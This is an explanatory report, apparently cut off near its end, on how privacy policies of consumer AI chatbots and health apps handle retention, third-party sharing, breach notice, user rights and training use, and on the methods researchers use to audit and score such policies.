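# What privacy policies of consumer AI services and health apps disclose and omit

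## What privacy policies are for and what the law requires them to say

A privacy policy is the public document in which a company describes how it collects, uses, shares and keeps personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. For a chatbot or a health app, this includes whatever the user types. Most websites and apps have a privacy policy, usually linked at the foot of a page or in a settings menu. It is the first place to look for what a company does with a question about a lump or a failing marriage that someone has sent to its chatbot.

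Privacy policies are part of an arrangement lawyers call notice and consent. A company publishes its practices, and when a user signs up, often by tapping a button next to a link, the company treats her as having known and agreed to the terms. In the United States, this arrangement grew out of Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bars unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Fair Information Practices, a set of data-protection principles from the 1970s. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that this leaves the consumer to investigate each company and then decide whether to use its service.

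Consumers rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them, according to earlier research that King and colleagues review. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated that reading them would take hundreds of hours. The policies have no standard format, and much of the prose takes a graduate education to follow.

Newer laws still require a notice but give less weight to a user tapping "agree". California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), issues the regulations for the state's consumer privacy law, the CCPA. Under the version in force since 1 January 2026, accepting broad terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matter does not count as consent. But a company needs consent only for uses that do not fit the context in which it collected the data, so the rule protects people less than it seems to. An app that finds cheap petrol nearby needs no consent to use the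 phone's location for that, but it has to offer a separate choice before it sells the location to data brokers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, treats consent as one of several legal grounds for using data and requires companies to tell people which ground they rely on. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) also lets a company rely on a contract or a legal duty instead of consent. If the company does ask for consent, it may not turn away a person who refuses unless the service cannot work without the data.

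Few users read privacy policies, so much of a policy's value comes from regulators and researchers, who can hold a company to what it has published. A policy is still the company's own account of its practices, and checking whether it is true requires examining the data the app actually sends.

### Five items to check

An auditor would need a long list of items to test a policy against the whole GDPR. *GDPR-Relevant Privacy Concerns in Mobile Apps Research* (Amaral Cejas, Sannier and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 56 concepts, which its designers built with legal experts to check whether policies are complete. Five items most directly cover what a person would want to know before typing something private. For each, the auditor looks for a disclosure, meaning a statement in the policy about one data practice.

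The retention period is how long a company keeps data before deleting it, given either as a length of time, such as thirty days, or as a rule, such as "until you close your account." Third-party sharing means passing data to anyone other than the user and the company offering the service, such as an analytics firm that counts taps or an outside AI provider whose model writes the app's replies. A breach notice is a message telling users that someone has exposed or taken their data. The term also covers the company's promise, in its policy, to send one.

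User rights are legal rights to see, correct, delete or move one's data and to object to some uses of it. Training use is the use of conversations or files to build or improve AI models. Services often offer an opt-out, a setting or request that lets a user refuse a practice that otherwise applies by default. Training use has no real counterpart in older apps, and it is the item that general-purpose privacy law covers least.

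All five matter more for a chatbot than for most software, because a conversation can reveal more than a form or a search. A form has fixed fields, so the company knows roughly what information it will collect, and a search query is only a few words long. In a chat, users explain their situation, and the chatbot's follow-up questions draw out more. King and colleagues give the example of a database entry that records that someone is HIV-positive, where a chat might also record that the infection came from injecting drugs. People also upload documents, photographs and voice recordings. Several chatbots now carry details over from one conversation to the next, and language models can infer personal facts that the user never stated. King and colleagues base their argument on examples and other people's research; they did not measure how much users disclose. The argument still seems sound, and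 it implies that removing names and phone numbers may not protect users, since the rest of the conversation may identify them anyway.

### Which services raise these questions

This report covers four kinds of consumer service. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions on any subject. Companion apps, such as Character.AI, offer a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. AI health apps use a model to discuss symptoms, test results or mood; some are standalone products and others are separate sections within a general chatbot. Other health apps, such as period trackers and step counters, may contain no AI but hold equally sensitive records.

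Consumer AI services and health apps overlap. More than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness before OpenAI opened a dedicated health section in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures repeated on the law-firm blog Health Law Advisor. Many people therefore use a general chatbot as a health service, however its privacy policy describes it.

Editions for employers and hospitals differ because a contract with the customer governs them. King and colleagues found that developers typically don't train on enterprise customers' data, while consumers have to opt out, if they are able to. An auditor therefore has to be sure which edition a document describes.

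### What the legal texts ask for

The European Union, California and China each set out in some detail what a notice to users must contain. In the EU's GDPR, Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, such as from a linked fitness tracker. California's requirements are in the regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). China's are in its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's more exacting *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), which took effect in January 2025.

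As Amaral Cejas and colleagues note, an app maker anywhere in the world must follow the GDPR if it handles the personal data of EU residents, and the Chinese law also applies to companies abroad that serve people in China. The CCPA covers only businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume, so a small app may not have to give Californians a CCPA notice.

| Item | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | CCPA regulations | China's 2021 law and 2024 regulation |
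|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | The period, or the criteria that determine it | Absent from the list for the privacy policy; the separate notice at collection must give the period for each category of data, or the criteria | The period and what the company does with the data when it ends; if a period is hard to fix, the method for setting it |
| Third-party sharing | Recipients or categories of recipients; transfers outside the EU | Categories of data sold or "shared", and categories of third parties that get them; categories of data that go to service providers, and why | Name and contact details of each outside company that receives data for its own use, with purpose, method and types of data, in a checklist or similar form |
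| Breach notice | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| User rights | Access, correction, erasure, restriction, objection, portability; withdrawal of consent; complaint to a regulator | Rights to know, delete and correct; where relevant, to opt out of sale and to limit use of sensitive data; instructions for making a request | Ways to see, copy, transfer, correct, delete and restrict data, to close the account and to withdraw consent |
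| Training use | Not named; falls under "purposes" | Not named; falls under the "specific business or commercial purpose" | Not named; falls under purpose and method |
| Extra for health data | The right to withdraw explicit consent, where the company relies on it | Whether the company uses sensitive data beyond a set list of purposes | Why the company needs the data, and the effect on the person |
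| Timing | When the company obtains the data; within a month at most if they come from elsewhere | Notice at or before collection; policy always online, with the date of its last update | Before processing starts |

The retention row is the easiest to misread because a California company can leave retention out of its privacy policy and still comply, provided that the information is in its notice at collection, a shorter statement that users must be able to find when the company gathers their data. The notice can be a link into the policy, but the link has to go to the exact section, not the top of the document. The statute behind the regulations, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig reproduces, also forbids a company to keep data longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed.

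Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list information that a company must give people but never mention a "privacy policy", so a company may spread the items over a main policy and several sub-policies (the product notices and help pages that add to it). If an item is missing from one document, it is worth checking the others before calling the omission a violation.

The three laws differ in what a policy must say about who receives a user's data, and a user who wants to know which company reads her messages may find that none of them guarantees an answer. For example, a small companion app might rent its language model from a larger AI company, which receives every message and handles it only on the app's instructions. Under the GDPR the larger company is a recipient, so the policy has to mention it, though a category such as "providers of AI models" may be enough. Under the CCPA it is probably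 a "service provider", which the statute distinguishes from a "third party", and the regulations then require the policy to state the kinds of data disclosed and the reason, but not who receives them. (The CCPA also uses "sharing" narrowly, for disclosures that serve targeted advertising, so "we do not share your data" can be accurate in California and still mislead an ordinary reader.) Chinese law requires the policy to name a recipient only when the recipient uses the data for its own purposes. A contractor like the larger company falls under a different article, which has no such rule.

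None of the lists includes breach notice, which separate provisions require in all three places. In China, Article 57 of the 2021 law, in the English translation by Stanford's DigiChina project (2021), requires the company's notice to give the types of data, the causes and possible harm, the remedies and a contact. A privacy policy that omits breaches therefore breaks none of the rules in the table, but it gives users no commitment about breaches that they could point to.

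The lists of required disclosures don't mention training use because they were written before mass-market chatbots or without regard to them. A company has to state its purposes for using data, and training is one, but the laws leave room for argument about wording. The CPPA asks for a description that gives consumers "a meaningful understanding" of why the company collects the data. It is very doubtful that "to improve our services" does that for someone whose therapy-like chats end up in a training set. The GDPR also requires a company to inform people before it uses existing data for a new purpose.

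Connecticut has gone further than any of the three. Since 1 July 2026, companies covered by its privacy act have had to include a clear and conspicuous statement about language-model training in their privacy notices (BCLP, *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law*). The statement must cover whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data for that purpose (Inside Privacy, *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*). An auditor can answer that question with a yes or a no, which is not possible when a notice only has to disclose "purposes".

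### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects health records only when they are held by doctors, hospitals, insurers or the contractors that process records for them, though many Americans assume it protects their health information wherever it goes. When a patient downloads her blood results and pastes them into a chatbot, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not the chatbot's, because the chatbot company is neither treating her nor working for anyone who is.

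Health Law Advisor applies this reasoning to ChatGPT Health and Claude's consumer health features, which both appeared in January 2026 and let users connect their medical records. HIPAA does not typically cover either. OpenAI also sells hospitals a separate product with options that comply with HIPAA, so the law can apply to a company's services for some customers but not others. HIPAA can also cover an app that a hospital supplies to patients as part of their care.

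Both companies said at launch that they would store health data apart from other chats and would not train models on them. Health Law Advisor describes these protections as voluntary and contractual. In *The Health AI Agent Rush*, Christakis (2026) counted five companies that launched such products between January and March 2026, these two plus Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity, and found that all five made both promises. He also stressed that a company can rewrite its policy at any time, and that federal law puts no limit on secondary uses of the data beyond the company's own commitments.

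The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published promises, and it has a breach notification rule for health apps outside HIPAA. State privacy laws add other duties. California, for instance, requires a company to give new notice before it uses sensitive data for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. But most of these protections start from the company's own statements. If the policy contains no promise about data retention or model training, a regulator or user has much less to enforce.

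## Finding every document that applies to a service

Because companies may divide their disclosures between a main policy and sub-policies, an auditor who reads only the main policy will record some as missing when they are in a help article two clicks away. An audit therefore starts with a search for documents, and this order works for most services:

1. Open the main privacy policy from the link on the company's homepage or on the app's page in the store, and check which of the company's products it covers.
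2. Follow its links to any notice about the chatbot, AI training or cookies. Read the terms of use too.
3. Look through the help center, then search the web for the company's name and the product's name, each with "privacy policy" and "privacy notice".
4. Create a new account, and save every notice that appears during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings.
5. Look for regional versions, and pick the one for the place where the user lives.
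6. Write down each document's effective date and the date of the visit.
7. Save a copy of every page, and look up earlier versions in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

Most of this routine comes from King and colleagues. The web search and the use of the archive come from *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which traced how AI companies' policies changed over several years.

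### Six developers, 28 documents

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose chatbots hold nearly 90% of the US market by some estimates. They started from each company's main policy and followed its links. Some of those pages were too general to explain what happens to a chat, so they also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the company linked to there. They found 28 documents as of May 2025, some of them FAQ pages. Six were from OpenAI: its main policy, a data processing addendum (a supplement on how it handles data) and four FAQ pages.

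In nearly every case, the sub-policies described practices that the main policy omitted, often about how chats are used in training and whether human reviewers read them. In the most extreme case, neither Amazon's general privacy policy nor the one for its cloud business covered AI training or the collection of chats. The only disclosure was a notice in the chat window of its Nova chatbot, which an auditor would miss without opening an account. According to the notice, Amazon may review and keep what users submit and use it to improve its services, "including AI models".

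The 28 documents are a minimum, because King and colleagues did not code every sub-policy. They also left out model cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside a new model, because they thought users should not have to search beyond the policy and the chat interface. That limit is sensible for judging what a company tells its users, but someone who wants to know whether a company has published a fact anywhere would have to look further.

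Smaller companies also scatter their disclosures. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's on Your Mind?*, had two language models read the policies of 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, and checked the answers by hand. Both models recorded the app Neurofit as disclosing that it collects audio, but the passage was in Neurofit's terms of use, which the company publishes on the same page as its policy. Both models also missed the one tracker (third-party code that reports user activity to another company) that the journaling app Stoic names, because Stoic lists it in a cookie table. Georgiou and colleagues counted the cookie table as part of the policy and the terms of use as a separate document. Another team could reasonably classify them differently and get different totals, so an audit should state what it counts as part of the policy.

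### The Californian idea of one comprehensive policy

Whether a fact is in the main policy matters more in California than in Europe. Under the CPPA's regulations, a privacy policy is meant to give consumers "a comprehensive description of a business's online and offline information practices". The relevant section, as reprinted in *Privacy Policy* by the compliance firm Prighter, also requires that consumers be able to print the policy as a document, which suggests that the drafters had a single text in mind.

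King and colleagues held the six companies to this standard and found most of the policies "anything but comprehensive". They said the practice raises questions about legal compliance but did not conclude that the companies broke the law. A company could reply that a page linked from the policy is part of the policy, or that a general sentence about improving its services already covers training. The first reply would not help Amazon much, since its notice appeared only in the chat window.

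King and colleagues found that companies had linked some sub-policies directly from the chat window and written them in plainer language than the main policy, so a user could read them while deciding what to type. But most companies don't email customers when they revise or add a sub-policy, as they do for a substantial change to the main policy, so a user who once read everything could miss a change in how the company handles her chats. King and colleagues want companies to repeat the contents of the other documents in the main policy.

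For each disclosure, the auditor should record which document contains it, as in "Human review of chats: stated in the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice, copy saved." If the entry is only "Human review: yes," the next person has to repeat the search and can't tell from the entry whether a user who opened only the main policy would have found the statement.

### Documents that move

Tao and colleagues began with 19 companies that develop language models and kept the 11 whose models had spread internationally and whose privacy documents were available in English. The companies came from five countries and included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The team collected 74 versions of the companies' privacy policies, going back to February 2021 for OpenAI, and 115 supplemental documents, up to August 2025.

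Their list of current documents had 52 supplements. Anthropic had 27 of these, most of them help articles, while ByteDance and Alibaba had none. For OpenAI, the list had five supplements, only two of them help articles, whereas King and colleagues had counted four FAQ pages a few months earlier. Two careful teams can evidently list different documents for the same company, so the number of documents is by itself a poor measure of how open a company is.

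Tao and colleagues also left out the main policies of Google and Meta, because these cover the whole business and would have overwhelmed the AI-specific text. That suits a study of how AI companies write, but an auditor needs to include them. King and colleagues, for example, found Meta's statement about how long it keeps information in a company-wide policy of this kind.

Some companies have moved material out of the main policy. In February 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum. Mistral moved its information on outside service providers to a page called the Trust Center, its text on cookies to a cookie policy, and its definitions to a data processing addendum. Anyone comparing an old and a new copy of Mistral's main policy might wrongly conclude that the company had stopped disclosing its service providers. Tao and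 colleagues call this a trend, though they give examples rather than a count. They suggest it lets a company revise one regional supplement without rewriting the policy for everyone.

Regional terms can be separate documents or sections of the main policy. When Tao and colleagues collected their documents, OpenAI had a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic's main policy had a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta had a UK version of its terms for AI services. Searching for the name of a law can miss these terms. OpenAI, for example, renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced mentions of the CCPA with "local law", so a search for "CCPA" would no longer find it.

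An audit needs a date because policies can change completely, and readers need to know which version it covers. Until December 2023, Mistral stated in its policy that it did not collect private or customer data. When it launched its product that month, it replaced that statement with a description of the data it collects. The archive holds copies only from particular days, so a reader can tell that a company changed its policy between two copies but not exactly when.

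### Apps with no policy at all

For years, the more common problem was that a health app had no privacy policy to find. In *Availability and quality of mobile health app privacy policies*, Sunyaev, Dehling and colleagues (2014) checked the 600 most commonly used health apps on iPhones and Android phones and found policies for 183 (30.5%). Two thirds of those policies did not specifically address the app, so about 62 apps, roughly one in ten, had a policy written for them.

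*Quality of Publicly Available Physical Activity Apps* (Bondaronek, Alkhaldi and colleagues, 2018) found a policy for 46 of 65 exercise apps. All 25 mental health apps that Georgiou and colleagues collected in July 2026 had one, although Headspace and Headspace Care, which belong to the same company, shared a policy. Store rules have probably helped. Apple requires every app to provide a policy and Google has a similar rule, according to *Exploration of Reproductive Health Apps' Data Privacy Policies*.

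However, the three studies sampled different sets of apps, so they do not track a single measure over time. The 2014 sample covered popular health apps of every kind. Bondaronek and colleagues drew theirs at random from top-ranked exercise apps in the UK stores in October 2016. The 2026 sample came from keyword searches of the US Google Play store, limited to apps with at least 10,000 downloads. All 25 had a policy, but even if they had been drawn at random, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about one in nine apps lacking one.

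Whether a search finds a policy can depend heavily on the type of app. *Comparing Smartphone Apps for Traditional Chinese Medicine and Modern Medicine in China* used the same checks for both types and found a policy for 38 of 40 modern medicine apps but only 28 of 41 traditional medicine apps. Price can also matter. Among the 79 apps in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, 74% of the free ones had some form of policy, compared with 43% of the paid ones.

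Researchers also differ on what counts as having a policy. Bondaronek and colleagues treated a broken link as no policy. In *Smartphone Apps to Support Self-Management of Hypertension*, 20 of 30 apps had a policy in English and another four had one in a different language, so the rate is 67% or 80%, depending on whether those four count. *The Complexity of Mental Health App Privacy Policies* (Powell, Singh and Torous, 2018) excluded every app whose policy link was missing or broken, so its findings on how hard policies are to read can't show how many apps lack one.

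Hendricks-Sturrup (2022), in *Pulse Oximeter App Privacy Policies During COVID-19*, examined six apps for measuring blood oxygen and counted a privacy policy only if it covered the app and users could reach it from the app store. Two apps had a policy that qualified. A third had a policy for the developer's website, which a looser rule would have counted. The paper also has a table of earlier studies, where the share of apps with a policy mostly ranges from about a third to three quarters. The lowest figure, 28% of 497 diabetes apps, looks like an error, because the paper's introduction gives almost the same figure as the share *without* a policy on a website.

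In the broadest count, 28% of more than 20,000 health apps had no policy text (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Together, the studies suggest that missing policies have become rare among widely installed apps. They don't show how common missing policies still are among the thousands of apps that few people download.

### From 120 search results to 12 apps

In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose apps to audit in enough detail for others to follow. To find AI health chatbots that an ordinary American might install, they searched Apple's and Google's US app stores for "healthcare chatbot", "AI healthcare" and "AI health". They took the first 20 results for each search in each store, 120 in total, because they reasoned that people rarely scroll further.

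They kept the eleven apps that were in both stores, had health features and an AI chatbot, and had at least 5,000 downloads on Google Play. They then added a twelfth by hand, a bot called "Health and Medicine" that runs inside ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had come up in every search.

ChatGPT came up every time, so the 120 results must include repeats, and "12 out of 120" does not mean that a tenth of the apps qualified. The market share of the 12 can't be calculated either, because the stores do not display total results. *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* (Huckvale, Torous and Larsen, 2019) took the first ten results for each search term, using an anonymized account so that the stores would not tailor the list. Because others had already attempted a full count, it could estimate that its 36 apps covered about 8% of the apps for depression and 6% of those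 for quitting smoking.

The filters that Yener and colleagues applied probably make the market look better than it is, because developers who maintain an app for both kinds of phone are likely to have more money and better legal advice than those who maintain a single version. The filters also removed companion apps, so the results don't cover services such as Character.AI. Because the researchers worked only from the United States, they could not tell whether European users would see different documents.

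The hand-picked bot, "Health and Medicine", was made by an outside company, AIResearchPlus.com, but runs on OpenAI's service. An auditor therefore has to collect both companies' documents and decide which company is responsible for each item on the checklist.

Apps also disappear. Sintelly, a therapy chatbot with over a million downloads, was among the 12, but Georgiou and colleagues excluded it from their own sample because it was no longer available. Once an app is unavailable, auditors may have only saved copies of its documents to work from.

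Yener and colleagues found that six of the 12 apps they studied presented no privacy policy during sign-up. With so few apps, each one accounts for about eight percentage points in every rate they report. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on the sign-up screen alone when collecting documents.

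## Writing a checklist and scoring the wording

After saving the documents, an auditor needs a list of questions and a rule for turning each passage into an answer, a step researchers call coding. Several research teams have published lists she could borrow, but the lists differ in what counts as an answer, and a policy that does well on one can fail on another.

### Four published lists

To audit 12 health chatbots, Yener and colleagues wrote three checklists based on Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, the CCPA, HIPAA and the Fair Information Practices. One covers what the app shows and requests during sign-up, such as a date of birth or microphone access. Another covers controls inside the app, such as a way to download health records. The last has 16 yes-or-no questions about the privacy policy. Two researchers created test accounts and used each app for at least 20 minutes to check things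 a policy alone would not reveal, such as whether a new user can switch off data sharing. The paper prints 45 questions, but the researchers tested their agreement on 59, so anyone repeating the audit has to guess the other 14.

*Privacy Policy Compliance of Chronic Disease Management Apps in China* (Ni, Wang and Qian, 2021) turned a voluntary Chinese national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification, into a scoring scale and applied it to the policies of 33 popular Android apps for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The scale has 61 items, grouped under 6 headings and 22 subheadings. Most of the headings cover stages in the handling of personal data, from collection to deletion. An item scores 1 if the policy complies and 0 if it doesn't.

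An app's final score is the percentage of the 61 items it meets, so every item counts equally. But Ni and colleagues scored each heading across all the apps by averaging the items under each subheading and then averaging the subheadings, which gives more weight to items in smaller subheadings. If a heading has one subheading with two items and another with five, each item in the first is worth 25 points out of 100, and each item in the second only 10. Nobody chose these weights, and a reader can't detect them from the heading's score alone.

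An average can also hide the item an auditor cares about. The subheading on security incidents averaged 18%, but its three items ranged from 3% to 30%, and only the 30% item concerned telling users. Totals have a similar problem because the scale gives points for a clear structure and an effective date, so a well-formatted policy can make up the points it loses by not mentioning deletion.

King and colleagues used the answers "yes", "no" and "not specified" to compare six AI companies. A "yes" means the company follows a practice, whether or not the practice is good for users. A "yes" on retention counts in an app's favor in the checklist by Yener and colleagues, but is a warning under King and colleagues' item "chat data retained indefinitely".

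"Not specified" covers both silence and ambiguous wording, so coders don't have to guess. An auditor will usually want to separate the two, because she can ask a company to explain an unclear sentence. In their table, King and colleagues mark Amazon as "not specified" for training on chats by default, but in their text they count it among six companies that appear to do so, based on the notice in the Nova chat window.

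Tao and colleagues started from OPP-115, a set of 115 website policies that law students labelled passage by passage. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it the most extensively used collection of its kind. A passage gets a category, such as data retention, and attributes within that category, such as the retention period and its purpose. Tao and colleagues kept this structure so they could compare AI companies' policies with older work, and added a category for model training. The new category's five attributes cover the sources of the training data, the type of data, whether the company first removes identifying details, whether users can opt out, and whether a separate notice explains more. They also added an attribute for the circumstances in which data reach a third party, since a chatbot may pass a question to a plugin that the user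 chose.

They then marked which attributes each policy covers. On average, American companies' policies covered 69.0% of the attributes and Chinese companies' policies covered 59.8%. These percentages are based on whether a policy mentions a topic, so a company can get the same credit for a vague sentence as for a precise one.

| Item | Yener and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | King and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
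|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | Exact period | Storage time limit | Whether the company keeps chats indefinitely | Period, purpose, type of data |
| Third-party sharing | An explanation, with examples or agreements | Contractors, sharing, transfers, public disclosure | Any sharing or sale | Recipient, circumstances, purpose, type of data |
| Breach notice | Mention of telling users | Handling of security incidents | None in the published tables | None in the printed version |
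| User rights | Ways to see, correct or delete data; opt-outs | Rights of the person, including copies and complaints | Opt-out from training | Access, editing, deletion, other choices |
| Training use | None | No heading for it | Default use, opt-out, sources of data | A category with five attributes |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | 1 or 0, then averages | Yes, no, not specified | Present or absent |

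None of the four covers all five items. An auditor could combine the policy questions from Yener and colleagues with the training category from Tao and colleagues, but she would still have to decide how strictly to judge each answer.

### One clause under three standards

Suppose a policy's only sentence on retention is "We keep your data as long as necessary." The policy passes if the auditor checks whether it mentions retention, but fails if the auditor checks whether it gives an exact period.

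The GDPR's standard falls between these because it accepts criteria in place of a retention period, so the auditor has to decide whether "necessary" counts as a criterion. A lenient reader might accept it, but a strict reader would object that users can't work out from it when their chats will be deleted. The strict reading seems better, since otherwise every company could meet the requirement with the same wording. The table applies the strict reading to four invented clauses.

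| Invented clause | Mentions retention | Gives criteria | Gives an exact period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We store your data securely." | No | No | No |
| "We keep your data as long as necessary." | Yes | No | No |
| "We keep your chats until you close your account." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "We delete every chat after thirty days." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose ten policies contain these clauses, four with the one about secure storage, three with "as long as necessary", two with the rule about closing the account and one with the thirty days. Three teams could read all ten correctly and report rates of 60%, 30% and 10%, depending on whether they counted any mention of retention, a rule or exact period, or only an exact period. The average, 33%, answers none of their questions. However, one rate can set a limit on another. Every policy with an exact period also mentions retention, so the share with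 exact periods is a minimum for the share that mention retention.

Published studies don't always make clear which standard they applied. Yener and colleagues' printed question is whether the policy states an "exact" period, but their results describe the 41% of apps that passed as telling users how long the company would store their data. Without the policy passages, readers can't tell how they would have scored "as long as necessary". Meta's policy has a similar clause, stating that the company keeps information "as long as we need it" for its products and some other purposes, and King and colleagues recorded Meta as keeping chats indefinitely.

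Ni and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with total scores. The Chinese apps they scored averaged 40.4 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for 31 cancer apps and 46.2 for 64 self-tracking apps, which other teams had scored on different scales. They concluded that compliance among the Chinese apps might be slightly lower, but noted that differences in scales, laws and kinds of app could explain the gap. Those differences are enough to account for a gap of this size, so we can learn very little about the apps from the comparison.

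Reusing a scale makes studies easier to compare. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Privacy Policy Compliance of Mental Health Care Apps in China*, applied Ni and colleagues' 61 items to 115 apps and got an average of 60.8. Both averages cover only apps that had a policy. Because the items were the same, they can't explain the 20-point difference, but it could still come from the kind of app, how strictly the raters scored, or China's 2021 privacy law, which took effect between the two studies.

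Some checklist questions shouldn't apply to every app. Yener and colleagues recorded whether each policy mentioned compliance with HIPAA, and few did. HIPAA doesn't cover most of these apps, so leaving it out is usually correct and shouldn't lower a policy's score.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in *GDPR Compliance in Privacy Policies of Mobile Apps*, by Amaral Cejas, Abualhaija and colleagues. They used a program called CompAI to check 470 app policies against 19 criteria, some mandatory under the GDPR and others only recommended. Many criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, a policy has to describe transfers outside Europe only if the company makes them. CompAI normally gets such facts from a questionnaire that the company fills in. Without answers from the developers, the researchers chose defaults that made all 19 criteria apply. They reported mandatory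 information missing from 432 policies, about 92%. Under these defaults, a policy that doesn't mention transfers would count as a violation even if the app keeps all its data in Europe, so 92% is probably too high an estimate of how many policies break the law. The finding that 64% left out at least one right that every policy must state is firmer, because that criterion has no condition.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by recording, for each item, the passage she relied on, the highest standard that passage meets, and whether the question applies to the service. Someone with a different standard can then recalculate the rate without rereading every policy.

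### Agreement between coders

Two careful people will sometimes read the same clause differently, and researchers usually report how often with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each gave answers at random in her usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

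The correction for chance agreement can be large. In the study by Georgiou and colleagues, two co-authors labelled 24 mental health app policies with yes-or-no answers and agreed on 110 of 120 labels (91.7%), for a kappa of 0.83. In the study by Tao and colleagues, two co-authors sorted thousands of policy edits into categories and agreed on 92.8%, for a kappa of 0.92. The kappas differ more than the raw agreement because chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 51% for the yes-or-no labels and only 10% for the edits, which had many more categories. Tao and colleagues add that most of the edits were additions, often in groups, which made them easier to label. Their kappa applies only to the edits, not to their marking of which topics each policy covers.

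Kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost every policy, if one answer is rare. This is common in this field because so few policies mention breaches. If two coders read 100 policies and disagree on four, kappa is 0.92 when the other 96 split evenly between yes and no. It drops to about 0.48 when the coders agree on 94 noes and only two yeses, and each says yes to two of the disputed policies, although they still agree on 96%. A low kappa on a rare disclosure may therefore mean only that few policies contained it, so a study should also report the raw agreement.

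Yener and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66. If yes and no answers were about equally common, the researchers agreed on about 83% of the 59 answers and differed on roughly ten. They settled the wording of the questions and each scored a share of the remaining apps alone. Because only one person scored each of those apps, any later mistake or difference of opinion would go undetected, and in so small a sample even one matters. Ni and colleagues also divided the work, after both raters had scored 7 of the 33 policies with a kappa of 0.87.

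Lin and colleagues had both raters score all 115 apps, which is better practice. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two raters' numerical scores match, was 0.988. But in a trial on ten apps, the raters took an average of 22 minutes per app to complete the 61 items and a separate questionnaire on app quality, which is well under half a minute per item. High agreement at that speed is good evidence that the raters worked in the same way, but weaker evidence that they read closely.

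Clearer instructions can improve agreement. Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, scored chatbots on a 41-item framework that includes a section on privacy. In a trial run, their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.60. After they reviewed their disagreements and rewrote the unclear instructions, alpha rose to 0.81.

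Even readers with legal training disagree about how to label privacy policies. Three law students labelled each OPP-115 policy independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the category, according to *Privacy Washing* (2026). The finer details were harder to label. When the OPP-115 team merged the students' labels by majority vote, about a third of the mergers ended with an attribute set to "unspecified". Wagner's *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) used the same labels to train software but kept only those that at least two students had chosen. This makes the training data cleaner but removes many of the passages that people found hard, so software may look more accurate on these labels than it would be on a whole policy.

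### What 12 apps can show

Even if every answer is right, a rate from a small sample is imprecise. None of the 12 apps that Yener and colleagues checked had a clear statement about breaches. Suppose that 10% of all such apps had one. The chance of drawing 12 without it would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 28%, so an audit of this size would quite often find none. That chance falls to 2.5% only when the true rate reaches about 26%, which is the upper end of the exact 95% interval. (Some researchers put the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives 22%.)

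For retention, 5 of the 12 apps passed, and the interval is much wider, from roughly 15% to 72%. If the true rate were 15%, a sample of 12 would contain five or more passes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 72%, five or fewer would be just as rare. The result is therefore consistent with either most apps or only a few stating a retention period. An auditor would need close to 100 policies to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points either way.

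These intervals assume that the apps were drawn at random. Yener and colleagues took theirs from the top of search results, so the true uncertainty about the whole market is larger. An interval would mean little for King and colleagues' six companies, because they make up most of the US market and nobody is using them to estimate a larger group. A large sample also doesn't fix a doubtful question. The 92% from 470 policies has an interval of only about 89% to 94%, but that interval doesn't account for the default answers.

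A good audit also gives the number of apps beside each percentage, so readers can check that the percentage is possible. Yener and colleagues write that about 20% of apps mentioned encrypting data. Out of 12 apps, two would be 17% and three would be 25%, so the reader can't recover the count.

### Language models as coders

Reading a hundred policies by hand takes weeks, but a language model can do it in an afternoon. Georgiou and colleagues tested two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 24 policies that the researchers had labelled. The questions were whether a policy mentions collecting images, mentions collecting audio, names an AI provider, names a tracker, and mentions sharing data with advertisers. The prompt required each answer to include exact quotations from the policy. The researchers reread the policies to settle ten disagreements among themselves, then compared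 the models' answers with the final labels.

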